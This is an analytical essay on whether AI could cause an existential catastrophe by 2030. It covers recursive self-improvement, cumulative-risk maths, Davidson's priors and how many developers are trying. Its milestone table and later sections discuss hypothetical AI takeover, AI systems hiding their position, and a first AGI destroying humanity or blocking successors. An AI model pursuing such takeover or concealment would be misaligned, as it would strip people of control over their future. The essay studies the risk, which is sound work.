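# Could AI cause an existential catastrophe this decade, and does the number of developers raise the risk?

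## What the claim of catastrophe this decade says

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one is several decades old, and a small academic field now works on preventing it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of that field, limits existential risks to those at least as morally significant as human extinction. Mass unemployment or a deadly industrial accident would not qualify.

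People who expect a catastrophe soon worry most about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, describes why a company would want this. A model that is better than the company's own engineers at improving AI can work around the clock. Training a model also takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company with enough computing power to train one such model can run a great many copies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity without any rapid self-improvement, so an argument about RSI covers only one route to catastrophe.

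The claim is that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, by 31 December 2030, about four years from now. People often say "could cause" instead of "has a substantial chance of causing", which makes the claim almost impossible to deny. Few people put the chance at exactly zero, so the dispute is about how large it is.

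### The dates that the claim tends to merge

"AI timelines" can refer to the time until any of several events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, distinguishes between AI reaching some particular capability, humans dropping out of AI research, human decisions no longer mattering, AI systems being visibly in charge, and everyone being dead. The table lists the five milestones that matter most here.

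| Milestone | What has happened by then | Why the next milestone may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | A company would keep its AI rather than the best human researchers working without AI (a "superhuman AI researcher", or SAR) | Progress may run short of computing power or ideas, or people may halt it |
| Superintelligence | AI does nearly everything better than people do | People may keep control of it, or it may act as they wish |
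| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer prevent the catastrophe | The AI systems may have no reason to show their position |
| Visible takeover | AI systems are plainly in charge | The AI systems may leave people alive |
| Extinction | No human is alive | |

Humanity might also pass the point of no return before superintelligence exists, for instance by handing over so much of its infrastructure to AI that it could no longer reverse course.

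Even careful writers still conflate these events. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the start of an intelligence explosion as itself a point of no return, which makes loss of control part of the definition of fast progress. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for total extinction while others mean a gradual loss of influence. The point of no return is also hard to date, even in principle. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compared it to a spaceship near a black hole, which might in principle escape but in practice can't because its engines are too weak. Whether a society has passed such a point depends on how free one thinks it is to change course.

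The last milestone therefore needs its own forecast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and calls passing the point of no return that year a realistic but unlikely possibility. To take invented odds as an example, someone who gives a 50% chance to automated AI research by 2030, and a 50% chance to each of three further steps once the previous one has happened, gives the final step a chance of about 6%. Anyone who infers a short timeline for catastrophe from a short timeline for powerful AI still has to estimate the actual odds of the steps in between.

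### Three grades of self-improvement

RSI covers a range of situations, and the argument for a near catastrophe depends on the most demanding of them.

In the mildest grade, AI assists researchers by writing code and running experiments, while people choose the questions and judge the results. A useful measure of its effect is AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI in the research. This grade already exists. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's progress now runs at nearly twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

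In the next grade, an SAR does the research and human researchers are no longer needed. Progress may become much faster, but it can still depend on a growing supply of chips and slow down as the easy discoveries run out.

The strongest grade is a self-sustaining loop, in which progress keeps accelerating without growth in human effort or computing power. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, illustrated the threshold for such a loop with a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each fission set off, on average, 1.0006 further fissions. About 1,200 generations of fission passed every two minutes, so the reaction roughly doubled in that time (1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2), whereas an average of 0.9994 would have made it halve.

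Yudkowsky's chapter applies the same two numbers to AI. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain eventually dies out, but it produces an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, improvements, counting the first. So a loop that falls just short of sustaining itself could still greatly speed up research. At 1.0006, the chain grows until it runs out of some outside resource. Fermi's team added material slowly and steadily, and Yudkowsky concluded that smooth inputs can produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

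The analogy does not show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. Fermi could calculate his number in advance, but the equivalent for AI research may change as the work proceeds. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies this equivalent, the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", as the key issue. These returns are how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve its hardware and algorithms.

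Recursive self-improvement (RSI) also does not begin at a single moment. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working for the US government, thought a slow ramp-up, which would give people a chance to intervene, was more likely than a runaway loop. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon.

### From yearly hazard to cumulative risk

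A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. Adding up yearly hazard rates does not give the cumulative risk, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once.

Picture 1,000 copies of the world, each facing a hazard of 17.3% a year. After one year about 841 are left, after two years 707, after three 595 and after four 500. The yearly rates add up to 69%, but only half the worlds are gone, because each year's hazard acts on a smaller number of survivors. (The count after one year is 841 rather than 827 because the hazard acts continuously through the year. At low rates the difference disappears.)

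The general formula is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where P is the cumulative risk, H is the sum of the yearly hazards, and exp(−H) is the share of worlds that survive. Running it backwards gives H = −ln(1 − P), which one then divides by the number of years. For the four years to the end of 2030:

- A cumulative risk of 10% needs H = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, or about 2.6% a year.
- A cumulative risk of 50% needs H = −ln(0.5) = 0.693, or about 17% a year.

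The probability of a catastrophe this decade depends only on the sum of the yearly hazards, so all the risk could fall in the later years. If no catastrophe of this kind can happen until AI automates AI research, and that takes until the end of 2028, then all the risk falls in the two remaining years and the required rates double to 5.3% and 35% a year. Each delay in an early milestone makes a high estimate for the decade harder to justify.

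Yudkowsky noted in 2006 that AI has no actuarial statistics like those that let astronomers assign a small yearly probability to asteroid strikes, and he said this makes AI catastrophe more worrisome. The lack of statistics makes both low and high estimates harder to defend, and it is not by itself a reason to raise them.

### Where the argument comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good, is the classic statement of the idea that machines could design better machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

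Good opened by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, and much of the later literature on AI risk is about what happens if it is not. In 1959 he had already written that an explosion of this kind might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

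His timing was wrong. He judged that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions. The error does not refute the mechanism, but it is an early example of someone attaching the wrong date to a plausible mechanism.

Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument, which Hutter quotes, assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that computers take over the research. The next doubling then takes two years, and the one after it takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast. The following doublings take six months, then three months, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end the doublings sooner, and the total depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which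 may well be false.

Neither version includes the number of groups trying. That factor does appear in a remark credited to Yudkowsky: every eighteen months, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". The remark is a joke with a serious point, and neither the eighteen months nor the one point is based on any measurement. It is sometimes called "Moore's Law for Mad Science", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Its first printed source is unclear. It had appeared on Schneier on Security (2015), the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, by 1 October 2015, and Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* repeats it without a citation.

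Yudkowsky argued in his chapter that better hardware reduces how much researchers need to understand to build AI. His extreme example is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all by using an absurd amount of computation. More hardware does not make it correspondingly easier to build safe AI. But he also doubted that AI would be easy to build when it finally came. He expected several groups to make enormous efforts and one of them to succeed, rather than anyone with a laptop being able to do it.

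### The argument in premises

The modern argument combines Good's mechanism with the falling threshold. Here, an actor is an organisation, state or person that can decide on its own to attempt RSI. An attempt is one actor's effort, over a stated period, to reach a self-sustaining loop. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

1. Each year, more actors attempt RSI.
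2. Each year, a typical actor has more effective compute, which raises the chance that its attempt succeeds.
3. Any one success may be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, whatever the other actors do.
4. Precautions do not improve fast enough to cancel the effect of the first three premises.
5. Therefore the hazard rate rises each year.

A reader of Schneier on Security who signs as Anura stated the core of the argument in 2015: the number of people able to end most life on Earth can only grow, until it becomes likely that one of them will do it. The AI version does not require anyone to want destruction, as Anura's does. Yudkowsky stressed that few people would knowingly cause such a catastrophe, and that the danger is someone causing it because they are mistaken about what their actions will do.

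Another reader, JohnC, replied that people who fix problems hold most of the powerful tools and will stop anyone who causes a problem. This disputes premise 4. It is persuasive where defenders have time to react, but much less so if a single success can overwhelm everyone else within days.

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. Yudkowsky's chapter compares repeated attempts to drawing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs will turn up if you keep drawing. He applied this comparison to a world in which one hostile AI can destroy humanity despite friendly ones, and no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more. He thought that combination improbable. He found it more plausible that the first AI past a critical threshold would either destroy humanity, if it was hostile, or block dangerous successors, if it was friendly. On that view, the first success ends the series of attempts,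 so extra actors matter mainly by affecting who gets there first and how careful that actor is.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a rising hazard may still be tiny. An annual rate that starts at 0.01% and doubles every year produces a cumulative risk of 0.15% over four years. If it starts at 1%, the cumulative risk is about 14%. The premises imply that the hazard rises, but not where it starts. The hazard could even start to fall. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who examine how humanity might survive AI, describe a "technical plateau", where scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and a "cultural plateau", where humanity bans the research.

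To get a level, one needs numbers for three things. While the result is small, the hazard in a given year is roughly

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success is catastrophic.

With 20 attempts in a year, a 1% chance of success for each and a 10% chance that a success ends in catastrophe, the hazard is 2% a year and the cumulative risk over four years is 7.7%. Halving any one of these three numbers lowers the cumulative risk to 3.9%. Multiplying them is less reliable when attempts tend to succeed or fail together because they share methods, hardware or obstacles. The evidence also gets weaker from the first number to the third. Outsiders can at least try to count the developers, and experiments can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has yet seen a self-sustaining loop, so the chance that one ends in catastrophe has to be estimated from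 indirect evidence and argument.

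## How the number of attempts enters the yearly risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every attempt at a self-sustaining loop has a 1% chance of success in a given year, and that no attempt affects any other. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and all N of them fail with probability 0.99^N. For any yearly chance p, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the probability of at least one success in a year is 4.9% with five attempts and 39.5% with fifty. Ten times as many attempts raise the probability about eightfold, because some years would have two or more successes and each of those years counts only once.

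Homo Deus Lab's *AI Race Dynamics*, a web page on competition between AI developers, applies this formula to catastrophe. It assumes five actors with a 5% risk each, calculates a combined risk of 22.6%, and concludes that "More actors always increase total risk". This follows from the formula because each new actor multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a number below one. But the conclusion holds in practice only if a new actor doesn't change the risk from the others, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

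### Actors who differ

Developers do not have equal chances, so give each one its own number of attempts per year (r), chance that an attempt succeeds (s) and chance that a success is catastrophic (c). While the total is small, the yearly hazard is the sum over all actors:

h = r₁s₁c₁ + r₂s₂c₂ + r₃s₃c₃ + …

The table works this out for three groups. Every figure in it is invented.

| Group | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance an attempt succeeds | Chance a success is catastrophic | Yearly hazard |
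|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | 5 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Followers | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Small groups | 200 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% |

The total risk is 1.5% a year. Another 200 small groups would raise it to 1.6%, while five more leading companies would raise it to 2.5%. The number of developers is therefore almost no use for estimating the risk unless we know which kind is increasing.

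Multiplying three averages together can give a different answer from the sum. The groups in this example make 35 attempts a year, with an average success chance of 0.35% and an average catastrophe chance of 36%. The product is 4.4%, almost three times the true figure, because the most careless groups hardly ever succeed. The multiplication works only if the catastrophe chance is averaged over successes, which gives about 12% here. If careless developers were more likely to succeed, because precautions take time, the product would be too low.

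### When one leader has most of the chance

If a hypothetical leader has a 2% yearly chance of success and 49 rivals have a 0.01% chance each, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 2.5%. Doubling the number of rivals raises it to 3.0%, while removing the leader instead cuts it to 0.5%.

The contribution of lower-ranked actors depends on how steeply the chances fall from one rank to the next. If each actor has half the chance of the actor above it, the summed chance is (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) times the leader's. That multiple never exceeds 2, so even an unlimited number of followers would add no more than a second leader would. If each has 90% of the chance of the one above, the limit is 10, and the followers together can add up to nine times the leader's chance.

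The most capable developer need not be the main source of risk, though. If the chance of success halves at each rank while the chance that a success is catastrophic doubles, every rank contributes equally to the hazard. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 5% for the top developer, it reaches 80% at the fifth rank, so the doubling can't continue beyond that. Still, evidence that one developer dominates can't settle whether the number of developers raises the risk without evidence about how careful the others are.

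### Sharing out a fixed supply of compute

New developers need chips, and in the short run they may get them at the expense of existing developers. Suppose that N equal actors share a fixed total of compute C, and that each actor's yearly chance of success is small and proportional to its compute raised to a power a. Each actor contributes k(C/N)^a, where k is a constant, so the summed chance is

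N × k(C/N)^a = kC^a × N^(1−a)

When a fixed amount of compute is split equally among actors, the exponent a determines how their number affects the summed chance. At a = 1, doubling an actor's compute doubles its chance, so the number of actors has no effect. With diminishing returns, say a = 0.5, four times as many actors double the summed chance. With increasing returns, say a = 1.5, four times as many actors halve it, because each has a quarter as much compute and an eighth of the chance.

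A threshold is the extreme case of increasing returns. If success needs 20 units of compute and the world has 100, five equal actors can each make a serious attempt, but if there are six, none can. When every developer is below the threshold, merging them into one large project would raise the chance that somebody reaches a self-sustaining loop. The effect on the chance of catastrophe would depend on how careful the merged project was.

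All this assumes a fixed total supply of compute. If the supply grows in proportion to the number of actors, N, each actor keeps what it had and the summed chance rises in proportion to N, whatever the value of a. Nobody has measured a for attempts at a self-sustaining loop, or can measure it directly, because there are no successes to compare.

### Attempts that fail together

Developers who use similar chips and training methods may all run into the same obstacle. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that no current method can work at all, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success, as in the independent case. But the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can't exceed 50%, however many attempts there are, whereas with independent attempts it approaches 100%.

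| Attempts in the year | Independent, 1% each | Shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% |

The shared obstacle makes almost no difference to the risk with five attempts, but halves it with 500. Further attempts add almost no risk, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the methods work. So correlation weakens the argument based on thousands of possible developers much more than the one based on a handful of leading developers.

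When attempts are correlated, a failure is also evidence about the next attempt. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, illustrates this with a red button. A hidden coin toss sets the chance that each press makes a popping sound at either 80% or 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, that is strong evidence for the 1% setting, and by Bayes' rule the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%.

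The same reasoning applies to the shared obstacle. If 50 attempts fail in the first year, the chance that current methods can work falls from 50% to 27%, and the chance of a success within the year falls from 32% in the first year to 17% in the second. If the failures continue, it falls to 7% in the third year and 3% in the fourth. The hazard falls every year even though nobody has become more careful or stopped trying.

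This decline depends on developers repeating the same experiment. If the obstacle is a shortage of compute, the failure of this year's attempts is weak evidence about next year's larger ones. Anyone who argues that the hazard rises must therefore hold that each year's attempts differ from the failed ones in some way that matters, most obviously in using more effective compute.

Shared methods can also make attempts succeed together. With 50 attempts in the example, the chance of two or more successes in the same year is 8.9% if the attempts are independent and 13.2% if they share an obstacle. This makes it less likely that the first success will end the series.

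### When the first success ends the series

As the previous section mentioned, Yudkowsky thinks the first AI past a critical threshold would probably either destroy humanity or block dangerous successors. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one advanced AI or several would be safer, describes a thought experiment that is useful for testing this view. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it acts as people would want.

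If AGIs keep arriving and every one has to be aligned, the risk rises with each arrival. The chance that all are aligned is 10% with one AGI, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. If the first AGI alone determines the outcome, the chance of a good outcome stays at 10% however many other developers were trying.

Most realistic cases lie in between. Let λ be the number of successes per year that would occur if nothing stopped the series, c the share that are catastrophic, and b the share that are safe and also block all later attempts. The remaining successes do neither. Over T years the chance of catastrophe is

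P = c/(c + b) × [1 − exp(−λ(c + b)T)]

In the long run the bracket approaches 1, so the number of attempts no longer affects the result. More actors then make the outcome come sooner but don't change the odds, unless they also change c or b.

The number of attempts still matters over four years. In the previous section's invented example, with 20 attempts a year (λ = 0.2, c = 0.1), the cumulative risk was 7.7% without blocking. If half of all successes would block later attempts, the risk falls slightly, to 6.4%. Blocking reduces the risk only when another success would otherwise follow, and the chance of two or more successes within four years is about 19%. With 200 attempts a year, the cumulative risk is 55% without blocking and 16.5% with it. Pre-emption is therefore a strong reply to claims of a very large number of attempts, but a weak one when attempts are few.

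It also requires the first successful developer to be able to stop everyone else, to choose to do so, and to act before the next success. A group that used AI to impose permanent control on everyone else might take away humanity's ability to shape its future, in which case its success should be counted in c.

### Estimating the chance from a record of failure

Every formula so far requires a chance of success, which can't be calculated from past successes because there are none. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates it from the failures. He defines success as AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and compute has gone into the field, and that AGI still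 does not exist. Davidson asks what they should believe about the chance of AGI in 2021.

The mathematician Laplace devised a rule for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial. Sixty-four years without AGI, up to the end of 2020, give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

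He therefore lets the starting point vary:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n)

Here f is the first-trial chance, the chance of success one would have given the first year of effort before it began. The general version divides n by another number, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but Davidson mostly sets that number to 1. His preferred f is 1/300. After 64 failures that becomes 1/364, or 0.27% for the next year, and 4.2% by the end of 2036. Someone who expected the problem to be hard learns little from failure, so the same 64 failures that lower Laplace's ½ to 1/66 lower 1/300 only to 1/364.

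The estimate depends mostly on the choice of f, as Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also emphasises. Raising f from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the 2036 estimate from 1.5% to 8.9%. Davidson bases f on comparisons. He lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and cites data suggesting that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

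The most interesting choice for the argument about the number of developers is what to count as a trial. Davidson uses three definitions, and the last column follows from them.

| One trial | AGI by end of 2036, central estimate | Range | What one more developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% | Nothing |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 8% | 2–15% | Its share of the growth in total research |
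| A 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system so far | 15% | 2–25% | Nothing, unless it sets a new record |

None of these definitions treats each developer as a separate trial. Davidson considered counting every researcher-year as one trial, which would have come close, but decided against it because, with a growing workforce, it concentrates the chance of success in a narrow band of years. He thought this was unjustified given how little anyone knew about the difficulty.

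His alternative rests on a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far past progress helps or hinders new progress. Twentieth-century research workforces grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of all researcher-years so far. Each 1% added to R then raises A by the same percentage. At φ = 0.5, for example, it raises A by about 2%. Davidson assumes that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

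This weakens the claim that more actors mean a rising hazard. If total research grows by 11% a year, it passes through about 10.5 steps of 1% every year, each counting as one trial, whether the field has a thousand researchers or a hundred thousand. Permanently doubling the workforce, with the same growth afterwards, adds about 70 steps, or roughly six and a half years' worth of progress, and then the yearly number of steps returns to its earlier level. Steady exponential growth in the number of people trying therefore keeps the number of trials per year constant, and the hazard rises only if that growth speeds up or something else raises the odds for each trial.

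That conclusion depends on treating research as a pool shared by all developers. Developers who keep their methods secret duplicate each other's work, and their different bets are more like independent attempts. Attempts at a self-sustaining loop probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Even so, the simple formula with N independent attempts is closer to an upper limit on the effect of extra developers than to a best guess, as long as newcomers do not make the existing developers more capable or more reckless.

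Davidson combined the three definitions, gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. The weight on impossibility works like the shared obstacle above. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum thread where he answered critics, he described someone who starts with 20% on "impossible" and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. By 2020, that person should be 92% sure that AGI is impossible and give only a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Because the rule starts with a high chance of success on the first trial, decades of failure become strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Lowering the first-trial chance to 1/100 raises the 2036 forecast to 6.3%.

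The estimates fall as years pass without AGI. Davidson's 8% falls to 4.6% if there is no AGI by the end of 2025. Using only the calendar-year definition, with f = 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the rule gives about a 1.1% chance of AGI in the four years to the end of 2030.

### How far to trust the estimate

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the assumption of a constant chance per trial "utterly wrong" and doubted that a "first trial" is meaningful. AI research builds on itself, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1987. Davidson concedes the point and tests how much it matters by modelling AGI as a sequence of steps. The yearly chance then starts very low, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow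 that there may be only one.

The reply works only under that ignorance. If we knew that three independent problems were unsolved in 2020, and each had Laplace's 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance of solving all three by then would be 0.8%. Davidson considers full independence an aggressive assumption, since progress on one problem usually helps with others.

A more serious limitation is that the framework leaves out everything known about AI itself. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021 and thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were so far from AGI. Five years later, the omitted evidence suggests the figures are too low. For example, the framework's imagined person in isolation would not know of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress runs at nearly twice its historical rate. The resulting percentages therefore deserve much less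 weight now than when Davidson published them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reasonably argues that the framework is still useful as an outside check because models built on the details of AI may share the same errors. The review also says the framework's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own central estimate of only 20% by 2100.

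These percentages are probabilities of AGI, not of catastrophe or of a self-sustaining loop. A narrower system might start such a loop before any system met Davidson's definition of AGI. As an illustration with invented odds, if AGI led to a self-sustaining loop half the time and one loop in ten ended in catastrophe, his 4.6% for AGI by 2036 would imply a risk of about 0.2% from that route.

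## How many developers are trying, and why the counts disagree

Between three and several hundred developers are trying to build self-improving AI, depending on what counts as trying. The table gives the best figure for each of four definitions.

| What counts as trying | Count | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring self-improving AI as an aim | 3 companies on a strict reading, 11 on a loose one | Late 2026 |
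| Being able to train a model near the frontier | 5 companies on a narrow list; 14 to 16 models a year in one forecast | 2025 |
| Running an automated research loop on small models | Probably hundreds of groups, but nobody keeps a register | 2026 |
| Working in secret | Unknown | |

The rows overlap, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI, for instance, has both declared the aim and trained frontier models. None of the counts measures the level of risk, because one leading developer may have most of the chance of success.

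### Companies that declare the aim

Companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement (RSI) is. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some leading developers use the term for any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Anthropic has used it both ways. In early 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quoted its researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that RSI "in the broadest sense" is already happening. A few months later the company wrote that nobody had yet achieved RSI systems, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, Der Spiegel, 2026). Both statements can be true, but the two definitions give very different counts of developers.

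A strict count includes only companies that have said they are building AI to run the research itself. Three clearly qualify:

- **OpenAI.** Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company was building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research "intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.
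- **Recursive Superintelligence.** The founders of this start-up, who include the computer scientists Richard Socher and Jeff Clune, want an AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns with every loop. Schlak reported that it raised more than $650 million within a few months.
- **Discovery Loop.** This start-up plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

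A loose count adds eight more developers. Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's research and development, under human supervision. Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", a remark quoted in the blog post *2027*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 of "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, though slowly, according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. Elon Musk's xAI also plans to automate more of its development under supervision. Business Standard (2026) describes a more modest effort at Microsoft, in which loops adapt AI systems to a customer's needs within access controls and fixed tests.

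The remaining three are further from the leading American companies. In 2025, Sakana AI in Tokyo helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program but not the language model inside it. Ricursive Intelligence, which is easily confused with Recursive Superintelligence, uses AI to design the chips that later AI will run on. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself.

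Several of these could move into the strict count. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that agents which build their own successors are a public milestone for every frontier AI company. If he is right, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI qualify too, and the strict count is seven. But "recursive self-improvement" can also be used too broadly. Axios applied it to Google's work on models that continue to learn after their training ends, though a model could learn from its users without doing any AI research.

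By this definition, the number of actors is growing. Investors have funded companies whose sole purpose is self-improvement, and *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a trade report, describes a new class of company forming around the idea. This supports the first premise of the argument for a rising hazard, that more actors attempt RSI each year, but it does not show that the newcomers have much chance of succeeding.

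### Companies near the frontier

The simplest way to count developers by their means is to list the leading companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses "frontier AI company" for exactly five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This definition leaves out every Chinese developer. It was chosen for an interview study, which did not measure which developers could train which models.

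The alternative is to count large models, which Epoch AI does by estimating how many arithmetic operations went into training each one. A common threshold is 10^25 operations, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have crossed it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024.

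*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) projects how much computing power will go into training and how developers will divide it among models of different sizes. It forecasts, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26.

The forecast looks plausible so far, at least at the lower end. If developers kept adding two models a month after June 2025, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028. To reach 306, they would have to add about 79 a year, more than three times the 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it.

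Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for these was nearly flat, at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A fixed threshold gets easier to cross as computing power gets cheaper, but this one rises with the largest run. So the number of models above 10^25 operations can grow because many more developers have reached what used to be the frontier, while the number near the current frontier stays about the same.

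For the argument about rising risk, the growing count is the relevant one if a self-sustaining loop needs a fixed amount of effective compute, since more and more developers will eventually have enough. The flat count is a better guide if the loop needs the best models and largest clusters of the day. Both counts are of models rather than developers. One company can train several large models in a year, so 15 models might come from 15 developers or from five.

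### Research loops on small models

Anyone with a suitable computer can now run a simple automated research loop. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a Python script of about 630 lines. With it, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session and checks whether the model has improved. The agent keeps the change if it helped, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else.

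No one knows how many people do this. The organisers of an April 2026 workshop on RSI at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, expected more than 500 people, according to Foom, an online magazine. If they came from groups of five, that would be about 100 groups. But some would only have come to listen, and many people who run such loops at home never go to conferences. "Hundreds" is therefore a guess, and the number could be in the thousands.

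Very few of these loops count as attempts here, because an attempt must be an effort to reach a self-sustaining loop. Counting them all would overstate how many developers are trying. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that experiments by Karpathy and others had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

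Earlier surveys of AGI projects had a similar problem. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries by searching scholarly papers, conference proceedings, project websites, the press and existing lists. Its follow-up, the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum), found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Part of the increase may reflect better searching, since a second survey can start from the first one's list.

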